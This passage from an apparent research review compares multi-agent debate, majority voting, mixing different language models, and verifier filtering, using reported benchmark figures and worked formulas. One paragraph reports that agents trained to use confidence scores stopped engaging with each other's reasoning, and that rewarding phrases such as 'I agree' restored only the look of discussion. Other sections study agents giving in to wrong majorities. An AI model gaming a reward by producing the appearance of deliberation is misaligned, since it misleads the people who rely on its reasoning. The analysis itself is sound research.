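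A more direct test supports the theory better. Choi and colleagues paused sparse debates on formal logic after each of three rounds and ran the next round five times from that point. For both Qwen and Llama, average accuracy in the reruns was within 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy before the round.

A flat average is weak evidence for the counting theory, though, because accuracy would also stay flat if no agent ever changed its answer. The changes in agents' answers are more informative. In the worked example, 18.5% of agents go from right to wrong in the next round and 18.5% go from wrong to right. But in the debates that Ferreira and colleagues ran, changes from wrong to right were nearly twice as common as the reverse, so discussion improved the average agent's accuracy.

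### An argument can carry more information than a vote

The theory treats another agent's answer as just a vote. An agent that reads "6, because two dozen is 24" adds one count for 6, and one that reads "3, because two dozen is 12" adds one count for 3. The theory leaves out a real agent's ability to check which reason is true and to do new calculations of its own. It therefore can't explain why *The Cost of Consensus* found large gains when agents revised alone after a first answer that was limited in length.

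Suppose, in the worked example, that a correct answer adds two counts because its argument holds up when checked, and a wrong answer adds only one. The four possible results are (8, 1), (6, 2), (4, 3) and (2, 4). In one round, an agent's average chance of being right rises from 66.7% to 73.6%, and the vote's rises from 74.1% to 80.5%. So even a moderate ability to tell good arguments from bad ones makes discussion useful.

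*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds this ability to the theory as a term for the agent's private critique of what it has read. If the critique favours the correct answer more strongly than the agent's existing belief does, the agent's expected belief in that answer rises.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a rival theory in which debate amplifies correct answers. In the rival theory, agents do better in the next round if at least one current answer fits the truth than if none does. This is also consistent with the counting theory, since in the worked example one correct answer out of three leaves each agent with a belief of 1/2, while none leaves it with 1/3. The theories disagree about whether a correct answer persuades agents more than a wrong one does.

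The theory also needs a fixed list of answers to count. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no such list and that a judge scores its quality on a continuous scale. The proof therefore doesn't apply, so debate could make the writing better or worse.

Votes alone can also lose information, because an agent with strong evidence and an agent with a weak guess each cast one vote. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) argues more generally that both voting and debate can be less informative than pooling the agents' private evidence. Sharing confidence can recover some of the lost information.

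### Locking in answers and following the majority

Choi and colleagues tested three rules that favor correct answers. Under the first, the program keeps an agent's correct answer for all later rounds. In the worked example, this would raise an agent's chance of being right to 85.2% after one round, and the vote's to 91.7%. But the program must have the correct answer in advance, so the rule only shows how much a perfect safeguard could improve accuracy. Lucky guesses also accumulate under this rule. On a benchmark with two options per question, it raised accuracy from 50.7% to 59.7%.

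The other two rules use the majority answer in place of the correct one. Under one of them, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. Under the other, each agent adopts the majority answer with a probability of 30% and otherwise writes a new one. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen2.5 7B over seven benchmarks, with five rounds of full debate. (The figure for ordinary debate differs slightly from the 70.5% in their main comparison.)

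| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.8% |
| Keep an answer that matches the majority | 75.2% |
| Adopt the majority answer 30% of the time | 75.8% |
| Lock in correct answers | 82.9% |
| Vote over the first answers, no debate | 76.9% |

The majority rules clearly improve debate, but neither beats the vote taken before the debate. With three agents and two possible answers, keeping majority answers can't change the result, because at least two agents start with the same answer, keep it, and decide the final vote. The rule therefore mostly prevents the debate from changing the first vote, and stopping after that vote takes less compute.

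### Diverse first answers and calibrated confidence

Zhu and colleagues made two changes to debate. The first gives the agents more varied starting answers. A program samples ten answers instead of five, then selects five that include as many different final answers as possible.

The second change adds a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer. In the theory, an answer then adds its confidence to the count instead of one, and the expected belief rises if correct answers tend to come with higher confidence. Untrained models are poor at this. The chance that Qwen2.5 7B gave a correct answer a higher score than a wrong one was 0.576, where 0.5 is guessing. Zhu and colleagues raised it to 0.754 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and then trained the agents to use one another's scores. This table averages the published scores over six benchmarks:

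| Average accuracy, % | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Vote over five answers | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate, five agents and five rounds | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Debate with diverse first answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Debate with both | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Both changes lift debate slightly above voting. Confidence also helped on two benchmarks not used in training. With Qwen, debate scored 91.1% on ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions, compared with 88.0% for voting. However, the debates generated at least five times as many answers as the vote, and the vote used untrained models. A confidence-weighted vote over the trained agents' first answers would show how much of the gain depends on discussion, but the published table doesn't include one.

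The results for diverse first answers show how hard it is for agents to recognize a correct answer. For Qwen, the share of questions on which at least one of the five starting answers was correct rose from 79.2% to 91.0%, a surprisingly large increase given that the average number of different answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61. Yet accuracy was only 0.6 points higher than with voting. Selecting for variety also removes duplicates, which are useful evidence when the most common answer is usually right.

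Zhu and colleagues' proof for this method assumes that a wider range of starting answers never lowers the chance of success, which is most of what they need to prove. Their evidence for the assumption is weak. In ordinary debates, the variety of first answers barely correlated with the gain from debate (0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama). Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 didn't produce more variety. Qwen often gave the same answer in a different language, such as Chinese or Korean.

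When Zhu and colleagues trained agents to use confidence, the agents stopped discussing each other's reasoning and wrote only a final answer. The researchers then rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think". This brought back the appearance of discussion, but an agent can write these phrases without considering anyone's argument.

### Passing on only some of the messages

Nguyen and colleagues changed what the agents read. After each round, another language model selects the answers that disagree most with one another and with the majority, and the program passes these on unchanged. The agents also see the last majority answer and a measure of uncertainty for each message. The results are averages over six benchmarks with four agents:

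| Average accuracy, % | Vote over four answers | Ordinary debate | Debate with selected messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3 7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5 | 68.9 | 71.1 |

With each of the four models, the method beats voting, by 1.1 to 5.9 points. But it also uses more generations, and Nguyen and colleagues report the better of two debate rounds, which gives debate two chances to score well.

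Disagreement also probably does not explain most of the gain. On arithmetic with Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary debate scored 46.3% and the full method 79.7%. When the selecting model kept similar answers instead of disagreeing ones, the score was still 73.0%. The 1.5B model's selector kept 92% of the arithmetic messages, yet accuracy rose from 63.7% to 74.7%. Much of the improvement must come from other parts of the method, such as showing agents the majority answer.

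Under the counting theory, removing duplicate answers can lower accuracy. In the worked example, if a program passes on only one copy of each different answer, an agent's expected chance of being right falls from 66.7% to 64.1%, because a correct majority no longer counts for more than a wrong minority. Removing duplicates helps only if agents judge the arguments well enough to make up for this loss, or if the majority is usually wrong.

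### Agents that abandon correct answers

Agents can also make answers worse by giving in to one another. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested two rounds of debate on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, in five runs. Agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. When three Llama 3.1 8B agents voted, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 58.6% on CommonsenseQA, from 61.6% to 57.8% on MMLU and from 87.6% to 84.2% on GSM8K. With three GPT-4o mini agents, it changed by less than a percentage point on each benchmark. Some of the worst losses were in teams that mixed weaker and stronger models.

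An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues see this as a sign of social influence, but an agent that only counted votes would do the same. In the worked example, an agent that has just answered correctly gives a wrong answer next time with probability 1/6 if both others agreed with it, 1/3 if one did and 1/2 if neither did. Paying attention to a majority is often sensible. The net loss of correct answers is better evidence of a problem, because it means agents gave in to wrong arguments more than to right ones.

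Wynn and colleagues then told the agents they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximize it. They took the idea from surveys in which cash bonuses reduced people's partisan bias. The prompt didn't significantly reduce how often agents abandoned correct answers, and in many cases they did so more often. Since the payoff existed only in the prompt, the experiment tests the wording more than the effect of a real incentive.

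### Agents that disagree but keep their answers

Qian found almost the opposite behaviour in newer models discussing opinion questions. Hostile instructions made the models express much less agreement, but 92% to 97% of their final answers still matched their first. After each message, a team member replied, rated its agreement with that message and gave its current answer to the survey question. The other members saw only the reply.

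A judge model from another developer read the replies without seeing the members' ratings of themselves and gave the same rating in 82% to 92% of cases, so the drop in agreement wasn't just due to how the members rated themselves.

In one mixed team, two members both completely disagreed with the statement that university matters more for boys than for girls. Under hostile instructions, one challenged the other's claims that university suits everyone and is a fundamental right. The other accepted both corrections and rewrote its reasons, but did not change its answer.

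Members often changed their answers when they strongly agreed with an objection. In two-member debates where one member partly disagreed and the other then strongly agreed with the objection, the member that agreed switched its answer every time in the GPT-5.6 teams and 55% of the time in the mixed team. These percentages are rough because each team had at most 20 sampled cases.

The low rate of switching would mean little if most members had started with the same answer. Qian therefore also privately told some members of the mixed team to oppose the message they were answering. The share of recipients who expressed strong agreement fell from 50.0% to 6.3%, but only 7.7% of recipients changed their answer, compared with 6.4% in the original debates. Some challengers may have been arguing against their own view, which could have made their objections less convincing, but opposition alone had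 little effect on how often recipients changed their answers.

Qian's measurements of answer probabilities suggest why. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the open-weight models in the mixed team, gave the option it went on to choose a probability of 45.9% when it had seen only the question. Once its own answer was part of the conversation, this rose to 93.0%, and later arguments barely moved it. The counting theory gives an agent's own answer the same weight as anyone else's, which is clearly wrong for this model. (The model wasn't allowed to reason during these measurements, so part of the jump may reflect the reasoning behind its answer.)

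The arguments did weaken Qwen's support for its earlier reasons. Qian asked Qwen to rate its previous statement from 1 to 7, once after the real message and once after neutral filler of similar length. With forced opposition, the average rating was 5.54 after the real message and 6.76 after the filler.

Agents that hold firmly to their answers on factual questions would keep average accuracy flat by not switching, whereas the counting theory predicts that they switch from right to wrong as often as from wrong to right. Qian suggests giving agents different information or tools, because agents with the same prompt and knowledge rarely have anything new to tell one another, but leaves testing this to future work.

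## Does it help to mix different models?

Using different models can give agents new information to share. Models from different developers may make different mistakes, and one could supply what another lacks. This does happen, but the benefit depends heavily on whether the models are about equally good. In most tests, taking a vote among the different models worked as well as having them debate.

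### The most that two models could gain

Chen and colleagues measured an upper limit on RealMistake, the benchmark for finding errors in GPT-4's responses. They took the verdicts of six models and imagined a perfect judge that believes whichever of two models is right. This judge errs only when both models are wrong. If A and B are the sets of responses that the two models misjudge, the judge removes this share of the better model's errors:

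1 − |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

If each model misjudges 20 responses out of 100 and they share 5 of these errors, the perfect judge makes 5 errors instead of 20, a reduction of 75%. If they share 16, the reduction is only 20%. Across all pairs and tasks, Chen and colleagues found reductions of 18% to 77%, and the reductions were larger for models from different companies.

Some of this apparent potential is luck, because a yes-or-no verdict can be right by chance. Suppose the better model misjudges 20 responses and its partner flips a coin. The coin is right on about 10 of them, so the formula gives a reduction of about 50% from random guessing alone.

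Even when the second model's answer is better, the system needs a way to tell which answer to use. In the same study, the collaborative debate between GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B had the best scores, but it reduced the errors on two of the tasks only from 104 to 99.

Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested whether a program called a router could predict from a question which model would answer it correctly. On a mixture of fairly easy benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%. A simple trained router closed about 9% of this gap, which could be chance, and two more elaborate ones did worse than always using the best model. GPT-5 mini, given a short description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the model that was best overall. It is apparently hard to tell from a question's wording which model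 will get it right.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

The largest measurement of how often models make the same mistakes comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

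When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture. They estimate from a regression that two models of average accuracy give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the MMLU questions both get wrong, compared with about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Models with different names may also be the same model underneath. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

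Part of the agreement probably comes from the questions. Many models choose the same wrong option when it looks plausible, and if the answer key has an error, good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked incorrect. MMLU has enough faulty questions that researchers have published a corrected subset.

Later measurements also found a lot of overlap in models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote over 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with 15 models, some of those correct answers must be lucky guesses.

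The overlap in errors is also large in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. By the earlier formula for correlated answers, three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, compared with 2.1 for three human forecasts with a correlation of 0.2.

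Combining models from different developers seems to help only a little. Among the 15 models Josef Chen studied, the average correlation between errors was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different developers. On the harder MMLU-Pro benchmark, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

Josef Chen argues that these pairwise correlations leave out the most important number, the share β of questions that every model gets wrong. No vote or router can be right more often than 1 − β, because each returns an answer that some model gave. Two groups of three or more models can have the same pairwise correlations but different values of β. Across 67 models, β was 5.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the value predicted from the pairwise correlations. That figure rests on 17 of the 330 problems, and grading errors may have inflated it. The best model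 scored only 83.6%, which is low for 2026, and a grading program that rejects correct answers because of their format could mark every model wrong on the same problem.

Multiple-choice tests exaggerate how many questions a group of models can answer, because in a large group at least one model will usually guess correctly. For each of 79 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond, at least one model chose the right answer. Without the answer options, there were 10 that no model answered correctly.

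### Mixed debates and mixed votes

*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) makes the best-known argument for mixing models in debate. It tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models and found that the methods often failed to beat a single chain-of-thought answer or a vote. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited the published scores of nine such studies. According to the audit's figures, the five methods averaged about six points below a single chain-of-thought answer.

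The 2025 paper then changed only the models. For each agent response, a program picked GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B with equal probability. The paper calls mixing a "universal antidote" and reports that it consistently improved the existing methods.

The baselines make this conclusion much less secure. The paper compares the mixed debates with the average of the two models' separate scores. If one model scores 80% and the other 70%, a mixed team at 77% beats the average of 75% but is worse than using the better model throughout. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also notes that the comparison includes a single chain-of-thought answer but no vote, and that the mixed version of one method, AgentVerse, scored below the version with GPT-4o mini alone. So the results show that mixing can improve a debate that includes a weaker model, but not that a mixed debate is the best use of the two models.

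Ferreira and colleagues made the missing comparison between debate and voting. They formed 80 teams of three from 19 small open-weight models, never putting two models of the same developer and generation in one team. Each team debated for three rounds and was compared with a vote over nine independent answers, three from each member. They also tested smaller and larger teams in which one model appeared twice. The scores are averages over arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

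| Team | Debate | Vote over the same models | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 88.4% | 89.4% | −1.04 |
| Two models, the stronger one twice | 83.0% | 85.7% | −2.68 |
| Two models, the weaker one twice | 79.8% | 81.4% | −1.63 |
| Four models, the strongest one twice | 91.9% | 91.8% | +0.04 |
| Four models, the weakest one twice | 90.5% | 90.0% | +0.56 |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. The loss for three-model teams is small, but it was nearly the same (0.93 points) on a second set of questions. The median difference was zero, so a typical team did equally well either way on a typical benchmark. Larger teams were just as accurate when they debated, but they had to process far more text.

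The members' ability explained most of the differences between teams. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, teams of three middling models 87.0% and teams of three weak models 75.6%. Mixed-ability teams fell in between. Ferreira and colleagues found no further benefit from including more model families.

Some weaker teams did gain a lot. In 19 combinations of team and benchmark, the debate beat the best member's single answer by at least ten points. In these cases, debate gained an average of 13.5 points and the vote gained 16.4. This is good evidence for pooling several small models, but the baseline is only one answer from the best member. A vote over nine answers from that member would also have beaten its single answer, and comparing the team with that vote would show how much of the gain came from mixing models.

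In other tests too, mixed teams mostly scored between the best and worst teams made up of copies of one model. In one set-up in *M3MAD-Bench*, Li and colleagues report that peer debate scored 63.6% with copies of the worst model, 72.9% with copies of the best and 72.9% with a mixture. In another, the scores were 29.3%, 62.6% and 61.9%. A mixture that scores this close to copies of the best model is useful when you don't know in advance which model is best.

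*The Cost of Consensus* found that mixing models gave less protection against a bad choice of model. Its mixed teams had five copies of each of two models, and in six of eight cases they did worse than a team made up only of the better model. On GSM-Hard, debate between Qwen and Llama scored 33.7%, compared with 58.8% for Qwen alone and 39.3% for Llama alone. But Llama and Ministral together scored 62.0%, although a team of only Ministral scored 20.7%. Debate among copies of Ministral had scored below its single answers on this benchmark, so adding a different model may have helped by interrupting whatever was going wrong among the copies.

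### Drafts from one strong model, or from several?

The mixture-of-agents method of Wang and colleagues combined drafts from six different models. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) kept the merging prompt but took all the drafts from the single best model, a method called Self-MoA.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, Qwen1.5-110B scored 65.7% when it merged six drafts from WizardLM once, compared with 59.1% when it merged drafts from the six original models once. WizardLM scored 53.1% alone, while the six models averaged 37.3%, so the mixed drafts were much weaker. Wang and colleagues had found in a similar test that mixed drafts scored higher, but they did not say which model wrote the single-model drafts. Li, Lin and colleagues suspect it was a weaker one.

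They then tried three small specialists: a general model for MMLU, a programming model for CRUX (predicting the inputs and outputs of short programs) and a mathematics model for MATH. The table compares one answer from each benchmark's specialist with 13 mixtures and with Self-MoA. The general model merged the drafts in the last two rows.

| Accuracy, % | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialist, one answer | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
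| Best of 13 mixtures, six drafts | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Self-MoA, six drafts from the best specialist | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |

Self-MoA beat every mixture on every benchmark. On CRUX and MATH, even the best mixture did worse than a single answer from the specialist. Self-MoA also did worse than that single answer on MATH, probably because the general model was too weak at mathematics to merge the drafts well.

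Self-MoA's advantage here depends on someone knowing which specialist suits the questions. When Li, Lin and colleagues treated the three benchmarks as one mixed task and used the programming model throughout, Self-MoA averaged 59.7% and the best mixture averaged 60.0%. That is effectively a tie, especially since the best mixture was chosen from 13.

They also fitted a regression to about 70 sets of drafts per benchmark:

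t = αq + βd + γ

Here t is the accuracy of the merged answer, q is the average accuracy of the models that wrote the drafts, and d is the effective number of different drafts. With q and d measured in standard deviations, α was 4.7 and β was 2.8 on MATH, 4.5 and 1.4 on CRUX, and 2.6 and 1.8 on MMLU. Both coefficients are positive, so more varied drafts help if their quality stays the same, but the usual problem is that the added model is worse than the others.

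The natural test is therefore to mix models of equal ability. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B each score about 66% on MMLU. Merging three drafts from each gave 70.7%, between the 69.0% for six Qwen drafts and the 71.3% for six Llama drafts. In another test, Li, Lin and colleagues merged 30 Qwen drafts and then added drafts from a second model. Adding Llama drafts raised accuracy by about two points. Adding drafts from the programming model, which scores five points lower than Qwen on MMLU, reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

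Josef Chen's results with newer models fit this pattern. He formed every possible trio from his 15 models and took a simple vote within each. On average, the vote scored 10 points below the trio's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below it on the easier mixture, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. He then compared repeated answers from the best model with answers from six models whose accuracy ranged from 74% to 86.5%. Errors correlated at 0.80 among the repeated answers and 0.42 across the six models. With three answers on each side, the mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average and led in all 60 random divisions of the data. On competition mathematics, where the models' errors overlapped more, its lead was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

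This is probably the clearest evidence that mixing itself can help, but the gain is small and requires first measuring the models' accuracy on similar questions. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proposes also measuring how their errors overlap, and choosing a team based on both. In its example, a varied group with an average accuracy of 72% answers a question correctly, while a group averaging 81% gets it wrong because nearly all its GPT models make the same error.

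### Strong agents with weak partners

In a debate, a weak model can change a strong model's answer, while in a vote it can only outvote the strong model. Wynn and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the much weaker Mistral 7B. Each cell shows the accuracy of the team's vote before and after the debate.

| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4o mini, no team | 74.8 | 82.6 | 93.2 |
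| Two GPT, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

Adding one Mistral to two Llamas was particularly harmful, and debate lowered that team's score by seven to eight points on every benchmark. Debate helped some of the teams with one GPT-4o mini and at least one Llama, but it usually only recovered part of what they had lost by including weaker models. Only one mixed team beat a single GPT-4o mini after debate, by 1.4 points on one benchmark.

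Some of the voting scores from before the debate are strange. On MMLU, the team with one of each model scored 57.8%, but replacing its Llama with a second Mistral, a weaker model, raised the score to 65.8%. The way the program breaks ties may explain this, so the 5.6 points that the first team appeared to gain from debate are doubtful.

In Chen and colleagues' consensus-seeking debates, strong agents gave way as well as weak ones, and two agents of different ability ended up close to their average.

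Ferreira and colleagues report that when the majority was wrong after the first round, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of copies of one model. This may be because copies tend to be wrong for the same reason, while a mixed team is more likely to include a model that gets the answer right.

These findings are compatible, because the same willingness to change answers helps an agent that is often wrong and harms one that is usually right. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple formula for this. If an agent is right with probability p, a wrong answer becomes right with probability c, and a right answer becomes wrong with probability m, then one round changes the agent's accuracy by

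(1 − p)c − pm

An agent's accuracy falls whenever p is greater than c / (c + m). With c = 0.3 and m = 0.1, the threshold is 75%, so an agent that is right 60% of the time improves to 66%, and one that is right 90% of the time falls to 84%. A team with one 90% agent and two 60% agents improves on average, from 70% to 72%, even though its best member gets worse. Real agents don't all have the same c and m, and a strong model may well be harder to mislead, but the formula shows why correcting many errors doesn't guarantee a better result than the strongest member's.

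The 63.7% figure also covers only cases where the first majority was wrong. In the ten mixed teams that Ferreira and colleagues followed round by round, the first vote was wrong on 15.4% of questions. Correcting 63.7% of those would have added nearly ten points, but accuracy rose by only 2.8 points by the third round. Either the discussion also overturned many correct majorities, or the 63.7% figure excludes some wrong first votes, such as three-way splits. Adding six more answers to the vote can also overturn a wrong majority among the first three, without any discussion.

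### Personas and temperature

An easier way to seek variety is to give copies of one model different personalities. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unusual personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, and put them in the agents' instructions. To measure how different a team's personas were, they compared the model's internal representations of them and calculated the determinant of the table of similarities. For two personas with similarity s, this is 1 − s², which is near 0 if the model represents them almost identically and 1 if they are unrelated. They searched all 19,600 possible trios of personas for each of their 23 models. The table shows how debate with personas differed from ordinary debate.

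| Change in accuracy, points | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three nearly identical personas | −4.3 | −4.2 | −7.3 |
| Three most different personas | −2.7 | −1.3 | −4.4 |

The harm seems to come from playing a role at all rather than from the variety of roles, because the most different personas did the least damage. Personas also failed at their main purpose, which was to produce a wider range of answers. The different instructions changed how well the agents answered, but more varied trios did not disagree more in the first round.

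These personas were deliberately strange, and more relevant ones might do better. The harm was also smaller for more capable models. With Llama 4 Scout, the largest model tested, debate with varied personas beat a vote over its ordinary answers by 87% to 83% on MMLU and by 91% to 89% on CommonsenseQA. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one model and 100 questions per benchmark, but it is a reason to test larger models.

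Varying the temperature between answers had no measurable effect on the accuracy of a vote. When Ferreira and colleagues sampled answers at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.0, votes were only 0.1 to 0.4 points less accurate than when every answer was sampled at the same temperature. Directly selecting answers that differ from one another, as Zhu and colleagues did, is a more reliable way to get variety from one model.

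## What does a separate evaluator add?

A group of models often produces the right answer without choosing it. In *The Cost of Consensus*, ten copies of Ministral 3 8B debated difficult MMLU questions. After the debate, at least one copy had the correct answer on 81.0% of the questions, but the team's vote was right on only 62.0%. Voting on repeated samples from a single model has the same problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used 10,000 answers from Llama 3 8B to each of 128 competition mathematics problems. With enough samples, at least one answer was right on 98% of the problems, while the majority vote stayed near 43%. Lucky guesses somewhat inflate the 81.0% and 98% figures, but the gaps are large, and an evaluator's only job is to close them by picking out the correct answers.

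### Filtering, ranking and revising

The simplest loop is a filter. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied this version:

1. The generator writes 64 independent answers to a question.
2. The verifier reads the question and one answer with its reasoning, but has no answer key. It writes out its own reasoning and ends with "Correct" or "Incorrect".
3. A program repeats step 2 for the other answers and keeps the accepted ones.
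4. The score is the share of accepted answers that are right, which is the accuracy of picking one of them at random. If the verifier rejects all 64, the program goes back to the full set.

A system can also generate answers one at a time and stop at the first one the verifier accepts. If the answers are independent, the first accepted answer is as likely to be right as any later accepted one, so generating more doesn't help. On programming problems, Iyengar found that stopping early gave the same success rate while using 5% to 25% less of the budget.

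The ranking loop is the best-of-N selection described earlier. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, distinguish it from filtering because a ranker compares candidates with one another, while a verifier checks each against a standard and can reject them all. The score may cover only the final answer or, as V and colleagues describe, each step of the reasoning. An evaluator that returns just a number uses less compute than one that writes out its reasoning, and *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) describes it as the more practical choice on a realistic budget.

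A critic reads the question and the generator's draft and returns comments, which the generator reads before revising its answer. Each round of criticism and revision takes two more model calls. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, when the critic has no more objections, or when an outside check passes. In *MARS* (2025), a reviewing model can mark an answer as incorrect, but the prompt tells the author model to revise only if it strongly agrees. This protects good drafts from bad criticism, but presumably also leaves some bad drafts uncorrected.

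### When does filtering help?

Suppose the generator is right with probability p. The verifier accepts a share p·TPR of all answers that are correct and a share (1 − p)(1 − TNR) that are wrong. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR))

Filtering helps if this is larger than p, which means that

TPR > p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)

Subtracting p·TPR from both sides and dividing by 1 − p leaves TPR > 1 − TNR, or TPR + TNR > 1. The verifier must therefore accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 60% of both correct and wrong answers has a TPR of 0.6 and a TNR of 0.4, so it leaves accuracy unchanged.

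Suppose a generator answers a question correctly 40% of the time, gives one common wrong answer 45% of the time, and gives various other wrong answers 15% of the time. A vote over many samples then picks the common wrong answer. A verifier with a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.7 accepts 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of all answers correctly and 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% by mistake, so 32/50 = 64% of the accepted answers are right.

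| | All answers | Accepted by this verifier | Accepted by a verifier with the same misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 64% | 41.6% |
| Common wrong answer | 45% | 27% | 52.6% |
| Other wrong answers | 15% | 9% | 5.8% |

In the last column, the verifier makes the same error as the generator and accepts the common wrong answer 90% of the time. Its overall TNR falls to 0.25, so TPR + TNR is only 1.05 and filtering barely helps. A vote over the accepted answers again picks the wrong answer. The vote would be right only if the verifier accepted the common wrong answer less than 0.32/0.45 = 71% of the time.

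With repeated sampling, rejecting wrong answers is more useful than accepting every correct one, because the generator can produce another correct answer if the verifier rejects one. In the example, raising the TPR from 0.8 to 1 makes 69% of accepted answers correct, while raising the TNR from 0.7 to 0.9 makes 84% correct.

If the system gives no answer when the verifier rejects everything, its chance of success with N samples is, as Iyengar derives,

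(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

where a is the chance that an answer is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted. In the example, a is 0.32 and s is 0.5. With a single attempt, filtering lowers success from 40% to 32%, since the verifier throws away some correct answers and there is nothing to replace them. Iyengar found this with a software agent that repairs real bugs. Filtering its single attempts through a language-model verifier lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

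The checks cost computation as well. If the verifier writes about as much as the generator, four checked answers take eight calls, which makes a vote over nine answers a reasonable comparison. These are the calculated chances of a correct final answer, choosing at random among accepted answers:

| | Vote over nine | Four answers, each checked once |
|---|---|---|
| Generator right 40%, verifier as above | 44% | 60% |
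| Generator right 40%, verifier with the same misconception | 44% | 41% |
| Generator right 70%, verifier as above | 90% | 85% |

The last row assumes that all the wrong answers are identical. So even a decent verifier can be less accurate than a majority vote on questions that the generator usually gets right. A verifier is worth adding for questions where the majority is wrong, provided it doesn't make the same mistake.

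The formula applies to one question at a time. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accept correct answers more often on easy questions, while the share of wrong answers they reject shows no consistent trend with difficulty. Using benchmark-wide average rates can therefore mislead. Iyengar used average rates to predict that, when choosing among 64 answers on GPQA, nine judge calls per answer would beat one call by 10.0 points. The actual gain was 4.8 points.

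### An evaluator compared with a debating peer

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide a method's gain over a vote on the same first answers into parts:

gain = H·R + U·I − V·L

H is the share of questions where at least one initial answer is right but the vote is wrong, and R is the fraction of these that the method gets right. U is the share of questions where no initial answer is right, and I is the fraction of these that the method gets right. V is the share of questions where the vote is right, and L is the fraction of these that the method gets wrong.

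A filter or ranker can only return an answer that the generator wrote, so its I is zero. Debaters and critics have the advantage that they can lead to new answers, but they still need to recognize a good answer when they have one. For four debating teams using the small model OLMo 3 7B on competition mathematics, H was between 3.3 and 6.3 points, yet all four scored lower at the end than in their initial vote.

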